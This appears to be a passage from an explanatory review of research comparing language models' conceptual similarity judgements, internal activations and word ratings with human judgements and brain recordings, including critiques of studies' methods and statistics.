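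Ordinal embedding turns these answers into a map. Each object gets a position in a space with 30 axes, and the probability of an answer depends on the squared distances D between the objects:

P(i is judged closer to j than to k) = f(D(i,k) − D(i,j))

The function f rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when j and k are equally far from i. Suppose the squared distance from the lion is 1 to the hyena and 3 to the banjo. If f is the logistic function, the model picks the hyena with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. As in SPoSE, the fitting procedure adjusts the positions to make the model's actual answers more probable. The number of answers needed grows roughly as the number of objects times the number of axes times the logarithm of the number of objects. With base-2 logarithms, that gives 128 × 30 × 7, or about 26,900, so 35,000 answers leave some margin.

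The researchers then compared this map with the human one, derived from the 66-dimensional embedding, using the Procrustes matching that Suresh and colleagues had used for tools and reptiles. The score, Procrustes R², is the share of the variance in the human map that the model's map reproduces once it has been shifted, rotated and rescaled to fit as closely as possible.

Because of the rotation, the score compares the overall geometry and can't show which named dimensions match. For example, a human map might have one axis for food and one for red, with the strawberry at (1, 1), the banana at (1, 0) and the fire engine at (0, 1). A model's map could have them at (1.41, 0), (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Neither of its axes stands for food or red, but all the distances are the same, so R² is 1. The comparison also requires reducing the human map from 66 axes to 30, which already blends the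 named dimensions.

Finding out which dimensions produce the agreement requires testing them separately. For each of 162 vision models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) separates 25 dimensions that the model shares widely with other models from 25 that are more specific to it, and measures how well each half alone predicts people's choices on 4.58 million THINGS triplets. Researchers could make a similar split for language models if they first fitted embeddings with meaningful axes.

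Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from Alibaba, had the highest R² in the ranking, at 0.492. Chance would give a score above zero, and 1 is probably out of reach, so this score does not mean the model is "half human". If two sets of 128 random points were spread evenly over 30 dimensions, the best rotation alone would give an R² of roughly 0.15. The human map is less evenly spread, which lowers the chance level, and the worst model scored only 0.025. People who read the 128 names and answered anchored questions would not match a map based on photographs perfectly either, so their score would be the natural benchmark for the models.

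The choice of fitting method matters much less. Studdiford and colleagues fitted the same human anchored judgements of 77 concepts with both SPoSE and ordinal embedding, and the two maps matched with an R² of 0.99. The models also ranked in nearly the same order when compared by correlating similarity matrices instead of by Procrustes matching.

### What instruction tuning changes

To distinguish the influence of each property, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts R² from all of them at once, with a separate baseline for each model family, such as Llama or Qwen. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, associated with an R² about 0.13 higher when the other properties were equal.

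The ranking also contains many pairs in which one model is the tuned version of the other. These pairs are better evidence than the regression because the two models share the same design and original training.

| Model | R² before instruction tuning | R² after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
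| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |

Tuning helps most of these models, but the size of the gain varies widely. Qwen2.5 7B gains 0.36 and Gemma 2 27B only 0.06, although the tuned versions end up close together. The gains probably vary because some untuned models often fail to do the task. They learned to continue text, so after a question they may repeat the first option or write something irrelevant. Such answers add noise to the map and lower R², regardless of what the model has learned about the concepts. It seems less likely that Qwen2.5 7B had almost no human-like structure before tuning while the 14B version had plenty.

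Studdiford and colleagues write that tuning brings models' representations closer to those of humans, and note that objects of the same category cluster more tightly in the tuned models' maps. But less noisy answers would also produce tighter clusters. R² correlates at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, which is consistent with both explanations. Each model also ran with its own default sampling settings, so the randomness of their answers may have differed.

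One could separate the two explanations by comparing the probabilities that an untuned model assigns to "hyena" and "banjo" as the next word, instead of using the answer it writes. Asking each question again with the options reversed would also show how often the model's choice depends on their order. If the gap between tuned and untuned models mostly disappeared, tuning would have improved how the models answer more than it improved their concepts.

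Instruction tuning usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A few developers release a version of the model after each stage.

| Model | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR |
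|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| Tulu 3 8B | | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The last row differs from the published table, which lists 0.358 as the score of untuned Llama 3.1 and 0.424 as the score after RLVR. In the full ranking, 0.358 is the score of the finished Tulu 3 model and 0.424 is the score of Meta's own tuned Llama, which went through a separate tuning process. With the row corrected, the first two stages still help in every available comparison. RLVR barely improves two models and makes OLMo 2 7B much worse. One model's drop is not enough to generalise from, but it does suggest that the last stage of training need not make similarity judgements more human-like.

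### Size, width and context length

Larger models tended to agree more closely with people. The correlation between parameter count and R² was 0.45, so parameter count alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in R². In the joint regression it added little, while three other properties still mattered: the width of the MLP layers (the part of each block that processes every word separately), the width of the vectors that pass between layers, and the longest text a model can handle. Each had a coefficient between 0.04 and 0.05, presumably for an increase of one standard deviation.

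Size may still matter. A network's parameter count depends largely on the width and number of its layers, so a regression that already includes the widths leaves little for the parameter count to explain. Such coefficients are also fragile. The number of attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, correlates with R² at +0.52 alone but has a negative coefficient in the joint regression. The paper's abstract names "attention head dimensionality" as one of the strongest predictors, although that property was not significant in the regression.

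Among the tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, the smallest, with 270 million parameters, scores 0.085, while the 4B, 12B and 27B versions score 0.438, 0.431 and 0.460. Most of the improvement therefore comes between 270 million and 4 billion parameters. The 27B model is almost seven times as large as the 4B but scores only 0.02 higher. Gemma 2 levels off too, with 0.321 for 2B, 0.440 for 9B and 0.433 for 27B. A single correlation across all models can't show whether scores level off like this or rise steadily with size.

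*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also found a modest effect of model size in a different task, in which five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten properties, such as animacy. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were all closer to people than GPT-3.5 was, but not equally on every property. Model size explained 15.8% of the variation in similarity across 100 pairs of one model and one person. Part of that variation reflects differences between people, which no property of a model could explain. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of size from that of age.

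The age of the models could also explain the role of context length. A question about a lion, a hyena and a banjo takes about a dozen words, so room for a hundred thousand more can hardly help. Long context probably just indicates a recent model, whose developers also improved the training data and the tuning. Studdiford and colleagues suspect that the tuning is responsible. They could not include the mix of training data in their analysis because many developers don't publish it.

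All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers repeated the regression on 10,000 random selections of 50 models and got similar coefficients, so the result does not depend on a few unusual models. But if wider models also had better training data, repeating the regression would not remove that difference. The results therefore don't show that widening a model's layers would make it more human-like. Testing that would require training models that differ only in width, which Studdiford and colleagues suggest as future work.

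The list of model properties may also contain errors. Its entry for gpt-oss-20b, which scored just 0.087, refers to GPT-NeoX-20B, a much older model from a different developer, so it is unclear which model produced the answers. One misidentified model would hardly change the coefficient for instruction tuning, but it could noticeably change the coefficients for properties that few models have.

### Different kinds of concept

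Models agreed more with people on objects that are typical of their category and on objects whose names have a single meaning. Ambiguous names are a problem because people saw pictures while models were given words. For example, a model given the word "bow" might treat it as the archery weapon when people saw a photograph of a bow on a gift.

Studdiford and colleagues also report higher agreement for furniture and containers than for animals and food, but this comparison is doubtful. Their chart labels its vertical axis as Procrustes error, on which higher values would mean worse agreement. The categories also differ in size, with seven containers and ten pieces of furniture but 20 animals and 31 foods. If the researchers rotated the map separately for each category, as their description suggests, small groups would automatically score higher, because seven points are much easier to match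 than 31 in a space with 30 axes. Drawing random groups of seven from every category would remove this advantage.

The main results held up when the team repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "rage". Instruction tuning was again a strong predictor of agreement, with a coefficient of 0.235, and wider layers and longer context again went with higher agreement. Emotion words have no standard photograph, so the contrast between pictures and names probably doesn't explain why tuned models look better. Tuned models would still benefit from following the instructions more reliably.

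Using only 128 objects does not seem to have distorted the results much either. The researchers collected another 1.2 million judgements on all 1,854 objects from the best model and one of the worst, then took the positions of the 128 objects from this larger map. Agreement with people did not change meaningfully for the best model and changed slightly for the weak one.

### GPT-5.4 and fastText

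Studdiford and colleagues added GPT-5.4, a much more capable commercial model from OpenAI, to see how high agreement could get. Several open models reached higher agreement than GPT-5.4, despite far lower scores on reasoning tests. Vectors from fastText, one of the older methods that Iaia and colleagues tested, scored notably high, although fastText is far smaller than the language models.

Across the open models, R² correlates at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but general ability and agreement with people are evidently different things. Some of the correlation may arise because weak models fail both at reasoning and at answering the questions properly. Once a model can do the task reliably, getting better at mathematics or programming does not in itself lead it to choose between the hyena and the banjo as a crowd worker would. A very capable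 model might also notice a legitimate similarity that most people ignore.

The fastText result needs more careful interpretation because fastText never answered any questions. The researchers used its vectors directly, but reconstructed each language model's map from 35,000 answers, including any noise in them. Some language models' internal maps may therefore be more human-like than the ones reconstructed from their answers. A fairer comparison would use the fastText vectors to answer the same questions and fit a map to those answers.

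Still, the high score shows that text statistics alone can reproduce much of the large-scale geometry, probably because so much of it follows categories. Words for animals occur in similar sentences to one another, as do words for foods. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues had found that word vectors did well on categories but much worse on triplet choices. A Procrustes R² near that of fastText is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more about objects than a simple count of neighbouring words would capture.

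### Does training on images help?

Du and colleagues found that their multimodal model was closer to people than their text-only model, with 42 dimensions that matched human ones compared with 31. Studdiford and colleagues found no difference between multimodal and text-only models when they analysed image training alone. When they analysed it together with other factors in a joint regression, image training had a coefficient of −0.102, and they suggest that current multimodal training may limit agreement with people.

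The negative coefficient is weak evidence. It is about twice its standard error, barely enough for conventional significance, and very few of the models accept images. Apart from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, the ones in the ranking appear to be the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, each tuned and untuned. The three untuned versions score between 0.127 and 0.147, which probably contributes to the negative coefficient. But the tuned versions had the same image training and score 0.43 or higher, so image training can't explain the untuned versions' low scores. Phi-3.5-vision scores 0.400, compared with 0.412 and 0.457 for two text-only models of similar size from the same series. A small disadvantage is possible, but these comparisons offer little support for a penalty of 0.1.

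Differences in input explain much of the remaining conflict. Studdiford and colleagues gave every model only words, including the models that accept images, so their study tests whether having seen pictures in training changes how a model judges names. Gemini Pro Vision and Qwen2-VL were given the photographs during the test. Qwen2-VL's similarity matrix correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.51 for the text-only Llama 3.1. Seeing that a particular fire engine is red can help on that trial even if image training has left the model's concept of "fire engine" unchanged. Du and colleagues similarly argue that showing a model photographs is essentially the same as giving it detailed descriptions of them, and such descriptions also brought Llama 3.1 closer to people.

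Differences in measurement probably matter less, though they may add to the conflict. Counting matched dimensions gives a narrow visual dimension as much weight as a broad one such as food, while Procrustes R² depends mostly on whatever spreads the objects furthest apart. Image training could therefore add a texture dimension and barely raise R². But this can't explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.51, because those figures are correlations between whole similarity matrices, and such correlations rank models almost exactly as Procrustes R² does. One study used odd-one-out questions and the other used anchored ones, but there is no obvious reason why that should favour multimodal models in only one of them.

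Comparing a model with a version of it that had added image training tests the effect of that training better than comparing models from different companies. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared text-only Llama models with their Llama Vision counterparts, giving both only text. The vision models' ratings of how concrete words are were closer to people's ratings. This is evidence against the idea that image training is harmful in general, but a rating of how concrete "banjo" is doesn't show which objects a model would group it with.

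*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) also compared such pairs, using questions about which things belong to which categories. It concludes that image training improved how models used their knowledge of categories more than it changed that knowledge. The vision-language model's accuracy also depended on how similar a thing looked to its category, while this effect was much weaker in the text-only model and could have been due to chance. So image training does affect how a model handles words, but the effects may be too small or too specific to change a map of 128 objects. Giving such a pair the same triplets of names would test this.

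### Newer models and photographs

The newest results with photographs come from an August 2026 study of visual grouping. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models: 23 commercial models, seven small open vision-language models and 15 image encoders, which turn a picture into a vector. One task used 500 THINGS triplets. The language models saw three numbered photographs in a single image and had to answer 1, 2 or 3. For the encoders, the odd one out was the object whose vector was not in the most similar pair.

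A model could match people on 39% of these triplets by always answering "1", because people's choice happened to be in that position most often. None of the seven open models beat this. CLIP, the best encoder, reached 49.8%. Ten of the commercial models did better, led by GPT-5.5 with 56.2%. With 500 triplets, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points, so the order of the top models is unreliable.

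Athreya and Malladi compare these scores with 86.3%, the ceiling for one person judging the same triplet twice. If each target is a single person's answer, as in the main THINGS dataset, the pooled ceiling of about 69% is the better benchmark. GPT-5.5 would then be roughly 65% of the way from random guessing to the ceiling, compared with 43% using the 86.3% ceiling.

Newer and larger models did not reliably do better. The table shows OpenAI's models with their scores on a second task. In this task, the models picked the odd one out of three plain colour patches, and the researchers compared the choices with people's colour judgements.

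| Model | Objects | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same position | 39% | 35% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 53.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 53.8% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 73.5% |

The scores fall into two groups, with the same three models in the lower group on both tasks. The upper group includes GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the series. It seems more likely that some models reasoned before answering and others replied at once than that GPT-5.1 suddenly lost human-like concepts and GPT-5.5 recovered them. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap about as large as the one between the two groups. Untuned Qwen3-VL models matched people on 37–41% of triplets when answering directly and 52–55% when reasoning first.

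If that is right, GPT-5.4's poor result in the comparison by Studdiford and colleagues may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for only the item's name. GPT-5.4 might agree with people much better if it reasoned first. Running each commercial model with reasoning switched on and off would show how much of the difference between models comes from this setting.

The question format may also have lowered the small open models' scores. Qwen2-VL 7B matched people on only 31.7% of the 500 triplets, no better than guessing, yet Du and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.70 with the same model. Averaging over many triplets makes a correlation look better than single answers do, but it could hardly produce 0.70 from guesses. Du and colleagues had asked for the chosen object's location and an explanation, while Athreya and Malladi asked only for a number, and several small models almost always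 answered with the same number. Athreya and Malladi's conclusion that open vision-language models express little human-like grouping therefore applies to these older models and this way of asking.

The colour scores are also relevant to the missing colour dimensions. GPT-5.4 Pro matched people's choices on 76.7% of the colour triplets, so at least some recent multimodal models can compare colours much as people do when the prompt asks about colour and the patches have no other properties to consider. Nobody has fitted an embedding to these models' choices among objects, so it is still untested whether they give the redness of a strawberry or a fire engine the weight that people do.

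## Checks against model activations, direct ratings and brain recordings

An embedding fitted to a model's odd-one-out choices describes how the model answers one kind of question. It may not describe anything inside the model or how it answers other kinds of question. To check, researchers have looked at models' internal activity, their ratings of single words, and recordings of people's brains.

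*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that similarity judgements can reveal a language model's representations much as they have revealed people's. It also notes an old objection from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that people's similarity judgements break the rules that distances obey. For example, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people in one of his studies judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. SPoSE also treats similarity as symmetric. An embedding can therefore predict choices well without accurately describing what produces them, in people or in models. Researchers can at least examine the internal activations of open models directly.

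### Answers and internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents every word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. To measure how similar two objects are, researchers take one list for each object and calculate the cosine between them, which is high if the lists point in similar directions. They can then identify the odd one out in any triplet without asking the model to choose.

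Du and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2-VL, using the 48 objects for which they also had the models' answers to every triplet.

| Correlation between similarity matrices | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and activations | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Answers and people | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Activations and people | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Du and colleagues take this as support for using answers to study closed models. But the answers and activations share only 30% of their variation in Llama 3.1 and 14% in Qwen2-VL. Llama's answers are almost as close to people's answers as to its own activations.

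Some of the overlap could come from general facts that any sensible system would pick up, such as that animals resemble each other. A partial correlation removes whatever both matrices share with the human one. For Llama 3.1 it is

(0.55 − 0.51 × 0.49) / √[(1 − 0.51²) × (1 − 0.49²)] = 0.40

The same calculation gives 0.13 for Qwen2-VL, so nearly all the overlap between its answers and activations is similarity that people see too. Llama's answers, by contrast, seem to reflect something particular to its activations, although shared wording in the definitions could have influenced both the answers and the activations.

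The choice of layer probably explains much of this. For Llama 3.1, the team averaged the last layer's activations over all the words in an object's definition. The model uses that layer to predict the next word, so its activations reflect what text is likely to follow as well as what the definition means. Averaging also gives function words such as "with" as much weight as more informative words such as "llama".

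For Qwen2-VL, the team used activations from the last layer of the visual branch, which turns a photograph into numbers before the language part processes them. The 0.38 therefore comes from comparing the whole model's answers with the output of its first stage. If the model connects a spanner with a hammer because both are tools, that connection may arise only later. Activations from the language part would be a much better test of whether Qwen2-VL's answers reflect its internal organisation.

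*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares human similarity judgements with the answers of recent language models and with their activations at each layer. The pattern across layers differed between models, so no single layer was best for all of them. Even small models had activations that matched human judgements well, but their answers matched less well. The answers matched as well as the activations only in the largest models.

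Du and colleagues found the reverse for Llama 3.1, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. But its answers had an advantage of only 0.02, which using a better layer could easily have eliminated.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* also helps to interpret the comparison of 77 models by Studdiford and colleagues, which used only the models' answers. Small models may have scored badly there partly because their answers did not fully reflect what their activations contained. The benefit of instruction tuning is harder to explain this way, because tuned models generally had more human-like activations than untuned ones. Tuning therefore seems to change more than a model's ability to follow the question.

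### Concepts inferred from definitions

Averaging over the words of a definition is a crude way to measure how a model interprets it. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a reverse-dictionary task, in which the model is given a description and produces the matching word. Their prompts contained some examples, each with a description, an arrow and the matching word, followed by a new description and an arrow. For example, after "Earth's natural satellite" and an arrow, the model should produce "moon".

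The researchers recorded the second-to-last layer's activations at the final arrow. By then the model has processed the whole description and is about to produce the word, so one list of numbers can represent the concept. Using a description also avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat".

Most of the analyses used LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model from Meta without instruction tuning, and the 1,854 THINGS objects. The model produced the right word for 79.5% of the test descriptions after one example and 89.5% after 24. Copying doesn't explain this accuracy. When the prompt paired the test description with a meaningless label, such as a random letter, the model repeated the label if it had no other example, but it gradually switched to the proper word as the researchers added correct examples for other objects.

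Xu, Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the similarities between concepts depended on the examples in the prompt. The similarity matrix from prompts with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the one from prompts with 120. With a single example, the correlation was 0.80. They call the resulting structure "context-independent". Suresh and colleagues had suggested that transformers lack a stable conceptual core, but they had changed the task, whereas all these prompts set the same one. Both findings could hold if a model's concept structure is stable across examples but not across tasks.

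The table compares how well these activations, fastText and sense vectors predict human similarity judgements. Sense vectors combine older word vectors with a dictionary database so that each meaning of a word has its own vector. SimLex-999 contains human ratings for 999 pairs of words and distinguishes similarity from mere association, such as that between a cup and coffee.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with SimLex-999 ratings | Human odd-one-out choices predicted |
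|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.46 | 43.5% |
| Sense vectors | 0.51 | 49.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.78 | 52.4% |
| Noise ceiling | | 67.7% |

LLaMA's activations do far better than the older methods on SimLex-999 but only slightly better on the odd-one-out choices, where they cover 56% of the distance from chance to the noise ceiling, compared with 48% for the sense vectors. Some of the remaining gap to the ceiling is presumably because only the people saw the photographs.

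Sorting objects into 23 categories from the activations was 90.6% accurate, but here too, prediction of odd-one-out choices was much weaker.

The method for comparing two lists of numbers also affected the results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used rank correlation because it matched human ratings better than the cosine did. With 48 examples in the prompt, the correlation with SimLex-999 was 0.77 using ranks and 0.71 using cosines. That difference of 0.06 is three times the 0.02 difference between Llama 3.1's answers and activations, for which Du and colleagues used the cosine.

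### Colour in the activations

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests of how well LLaMA's activations capture each human dimension. Neither test requires using SPoSE to fit a new embedding to the model, so a colour dimension can't have been lost in the fitting.

In one, they used the same deletion method as Du and colleagues to find the most relevant human dimension for each triplet, then counted how often LLaMA's activations failed to predict the human choice. The seven human colour dimensions had the highest failure rates, followed by texture and shape.

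In the other test, the researchers predicted each human dimension from all of LLaMA's activations and checked the predictions on objects they had not used for fitting. The predictions were good for dimensions such as "animal-related" and "food-related", and worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. Dimensions that were harder to predict tended to have higher failure rates (the correlation between prediction accuracy and failure rate was −0.82).

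These results make it unlikely that the colour gap in text-only models is just a side effect of SPoSE. They don't show that the models lack information about colour, because a definition of a mug doesn't specify that the mug in a particular photograph is red. A fairer test would use only objects with a typical colour.

Weaker human dimensions were also generally harder to predict, and four of the seven colour dimensions rank below 40th by total weight. But low weight can't be the main explanation, because white, red and black rank between 22nd and 27th.

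Even if a model's activations matched human data perfectly, that would not show how the model uses them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. Asking a model directly about a property tests whether it can use that knowledge in an answer.

### Rating words directly

Xu, Peng and colleagues, a different team, asked four models to rate words on 18 properties for which large sets of human ratings already existed. Seven properties, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is, are not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concern how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, including sight, taste and the feeling of the body's inner state. The other five concern how much people experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hand or the mouth. The sensory and movement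 comparisons covered 4,442 words.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. They received nearly the same instructions as people. The main change was that the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience things, because the models replied that they had no body when asked about their own experience. The models' ratings are therefore estimates of what people would say.

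As a benchmark, the researchers correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had rated the same words. They then correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people. The table shows the number of properties for which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Properties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
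| Non-sensory (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Failing to detect a shortfall does not show equal agreement, especially in small samples. But the benchmark for each non-sensory property used 22,730 pairs of people, compared with 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of movement, so a shortfall should have been easiest to detect on the non-sensory properties. The models did best on those properties, so the difference in sample size probably makes the decline look smaller than it is.

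A second analysis treated each word's ratings as a list of numbers and compared the distances between words, which is closer to what the odd-one-out studies measure. OpenAI's models agreed with people only slightly less on the senses than on the non-sensory properties, but much less on movement. Google's models already agreed much less on the senses, and their agreement did not drop significantly further on movement. Agreement therefore does not always fall clearly at both steps.

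### What image training adds to the ratings

According to the developers, GPT-4 and Gemini trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained only on text. If training on images helps, GPT-4 should improve on GPT-3.5 mainly for properties related to sight. Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how strongly each property relates to sight by correlating people's ratings of the property with their ratings of visual experience. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine but only 0.01 for taste.

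GPT-4's improvements followed this pattern closely. A property's relation to sight explained 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved. Its correlation with people rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for concreteness but stayed at 0.64 for how exciting a thing is. GPT-3.5 had plenty of room for improvement on both, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain the difference. For Gemini and PaLM, the relation explained only 26% of the variation.

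This is decent evidence for an effect of image training, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performs comparably to GPT-4, so image training can hardly be necessary for that level of agreement. Roy and colleagues compare text-only Llama models with their vision counterparts, which is more informative about the effect of images, though narrower.

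The ratings agree only broadly with the missing visual dimensions, in that both kinds of study find that language models differ from people more on perceptual properties than on others. But the sight rating measures how strongly people experience a thing by seeing it, not what colour or shape it has. A strawberry, a fire engine and a lemon could all score high. A model could therefore give human-like ratings without knowing that the strawberry and the fire engine are both red.

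The gap between GPT-3.5's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other was 2.8 standard deviations for taste and 1.4 for sight, so sight was not its worst sense either. Yet the odd-one-out embedding of a model from the same family has ten dimensions for food and drink. A model can evidently distinguish many kinds of food and still be poor at judging how strongly people taste things. Direct ratings of colour and shape for the THINGS objects would be a much closer check on the dimensions.

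### Comparing embeddings with brain activity

Brain recordings allow a comparison that does not depend on what people say. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is active. It records a response for each small cube of the brain, called a voxel.

Du and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 sessions. They analysed data from the four people who completed the whole study and tested the embeddings on about a thousand photographs that all four had seen. The voxels were 1.8 millimetres wide.

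In the searchlight analysis, they compared patterns of similarity:

1. Take all the voxels in a sphere 6 millimetres across, which holds about 20 of them.
2. For every pair of photographs, measure how similar the activity in the sphere is. This gives a similarity matrix for that part of the brain.
3. Calculate a second matrix for the same photographs from the 66 dimensions of an embedding.
4. Correlate the two matrices, then move the sphere to the next voxel and repeat.

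If two photographs of dogs produce similar activity in a sphere and have similar values on the 66 dimensions, the correlation for that sphere rises. The resulting map shows where similarities in brain activity resemble those in the embedding.

The other method, voxel-wise encoding, predicts each voxel's response separately. A regression estimates a weight for each of the 66 dimensions, using photographs that the same person saw in other trials, and then predicts the responses to the shared photographs. A voxel that responds mainly to food would get a large weight on the food dimension and small weights on the others.

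Responses to the same photograph vary, so the researchers divide the variance that the regression explains by a noise ceiling. If s is the ratio of signal to noise in a voxel and n is the number of times the person saw each photograph,

noise ceiling = s² / (s² + 1/n)

For a voxel with three viewings and signal as strong as noise (s = 1), the ceiling is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75%. An embedding that explained 45% of the voxel's variance would reach 60% of that ceiling.

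| Score relative to the human embedding | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Searchlight analysis | about 60% | about 85% |
| Voxel-wise encoding | about 90% | nearly equal |

These percentages compare the models with the 66-dimensional human embedding and do not show how much brain activity any of the embeddings explains.

The rows differ mostly as one would expect from the methods. Searchlight analysis uses the dimensions as they are, so an embedding with ten food dimensions and no colour dimension is compared with the brain in those proportions. Encoding fits new weights for every voxel, which can compensate for dimensions that are too strong or too weak. Avitan and Golan showed that such flexible adjustments can hide real differences between models, so the 60% and 85% are more informative about how the embeddings are organised.

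The likeness was strongest in brain regions that respond especially to faces, bodies or places. Du and colleagues also derived odd-one-out judgements from each region's activity. Of three photographs, they took the two with the most similar activity as the pair and the third as the odd one out, then fitted SPoSE to the results. The human and Gemini embeddings matched these regional embeddings better than ChatGPT-3.5's did.

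Du and colleagues call the brain results "compelling evidence" that people and models share fundamental features of conceptual knowledge. That seems too strong, because these brain regions distinguish broad kinds of things, as would any embedding with good categories. Running the same analysis with only category labels would show how much the 66 dimensions add.

### The CLIP step

The embeddings give values for the 1,854 THINGS objects, but the people in the scanner saw other photographs, often with several objects in them. Du and colleagues therefore used CLIP to predict the 66 values for each new photograph in all three embeddings.

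They first extracted CLIP's image and text features for the THINGS objects and fitted a regression for each dimension. They then applied these regressions to the photographs from the brain study. If c(1), c(2) and so on are a photograph's CLIP features, its predicted value on a dimension is

value = w(1)·c(1) + w(2)·c(2) + … + constant

The weights w depend on the embedding and the dimension, but the CLIP features c are the same whether the dimension comes from people, ChatGPT-3.5 or Gemini. Every value in the brain comparison is therefore a mixture of these features.

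This probably makes the three embeddings look more alike than they are, because the comparison leaves out anything that can't be predicted from CLIP, including ways in which a model differs from people. For example, if people and ChatGPT-3.5 both have an animal dimension, ChatGPT-3.5's might also give high weights to a few objects that can't be linked to animals using CLIP. The regression would miss these exceptions and predict nearly the same values for both dimensions.

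CLIP has a particularly strong influence on the encoding analysis, because a weighted sum of 66 mixtures of CLIP features is itself a mixture of CLIP features. The analysis therefore tests whether ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions select a useful set of mixtures, and CLIP features already predict activity in the higher visual areas well. Many different sets of 66 mixtures might predict this activity almost as well, which could explain why all three embeddings score so similarly. The features also include text, and since people wrote captions for the photographs in the brain study, some human descriptions may have entered all three embeddings at this step.

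CLIP's features can't fully explain these scores. All three embeddings depend on the same features, so the gap between ChatGPT-3.5's 60% and Gemini's 85% must come from the dimensions or from how well CLIP can predict them. An embedding fitted to CLIP itself also scored lower than the human and Gemini embeddings in the regions for faces, bodies and places. However, CLIP may predict dimensions that came from photographs, like Gemini's, more accurately than dimensions that came from definitions, so Gemini's higher score doesn't necessarily reflect better concepts.

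Du and colleagues could measure CLIP's contribution by replacing the 66 dimensions with 66 random mixtures of CLIP features. If these mixtures scored nearly as well as the human embedding, we could learn little about the language models from the similar scores of the three embeddings.

### Brain recordings for the THINGS objects

Xu, Zhang and colleagues avoided this step because they used recordings of three people viewing 8,740 photographs of 720 THINGS objects. LLaMA3-70B's activations for those objects came directly from the reverse-dictionary task. The researchers averaged each person's responses to the different photographs of an object and used regression to predict each voxel's response. They tested the predictions on objects left out of the fitting.

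The activations predicted responses across much of the visual cortex, especially in the areas for faces, bodies and places. They also predicted some activity in the earliest visual areas, which process simple features such as edges. A text-only model can presumably predict this activity because objects of the same kind often look alike in photographs.

The researchers then measured how much LLaMA's activations and the 66-dimensional human embedding each contributed, by comparing predictions from both together with predictions from each alone:

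explained only by LLaMA = explained by both together − explained by the human embedding alone

In an invented example where the human embedding alone explains 27% of the variance, LLaMA alone 24% and both together 30%, LLaMA adds 3 percentage points of its own, the human embedding adds 6, and they share the other 21. The real results also showed a large shared part, mainly in the higher visual areas. LLaMA added a modest amount there, and the human embedding added more in the early visual areas. The variance that LLaMA missed in those early areas corresponded to the colour, texture and shape dimensions that its activations had failed to predict.

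This is better evidence than the results that passed through CLIP, although the regression still fitted new weights for every voxel. It shows that a model trained only on text can organise objects in a way that helps predict brain activity when people see them, but not that the 66 dimensions from ChatGPT-3.5's answers do the same. That would be easy to test with the same recordings, because all 720 objects already have weights on those dimensions.

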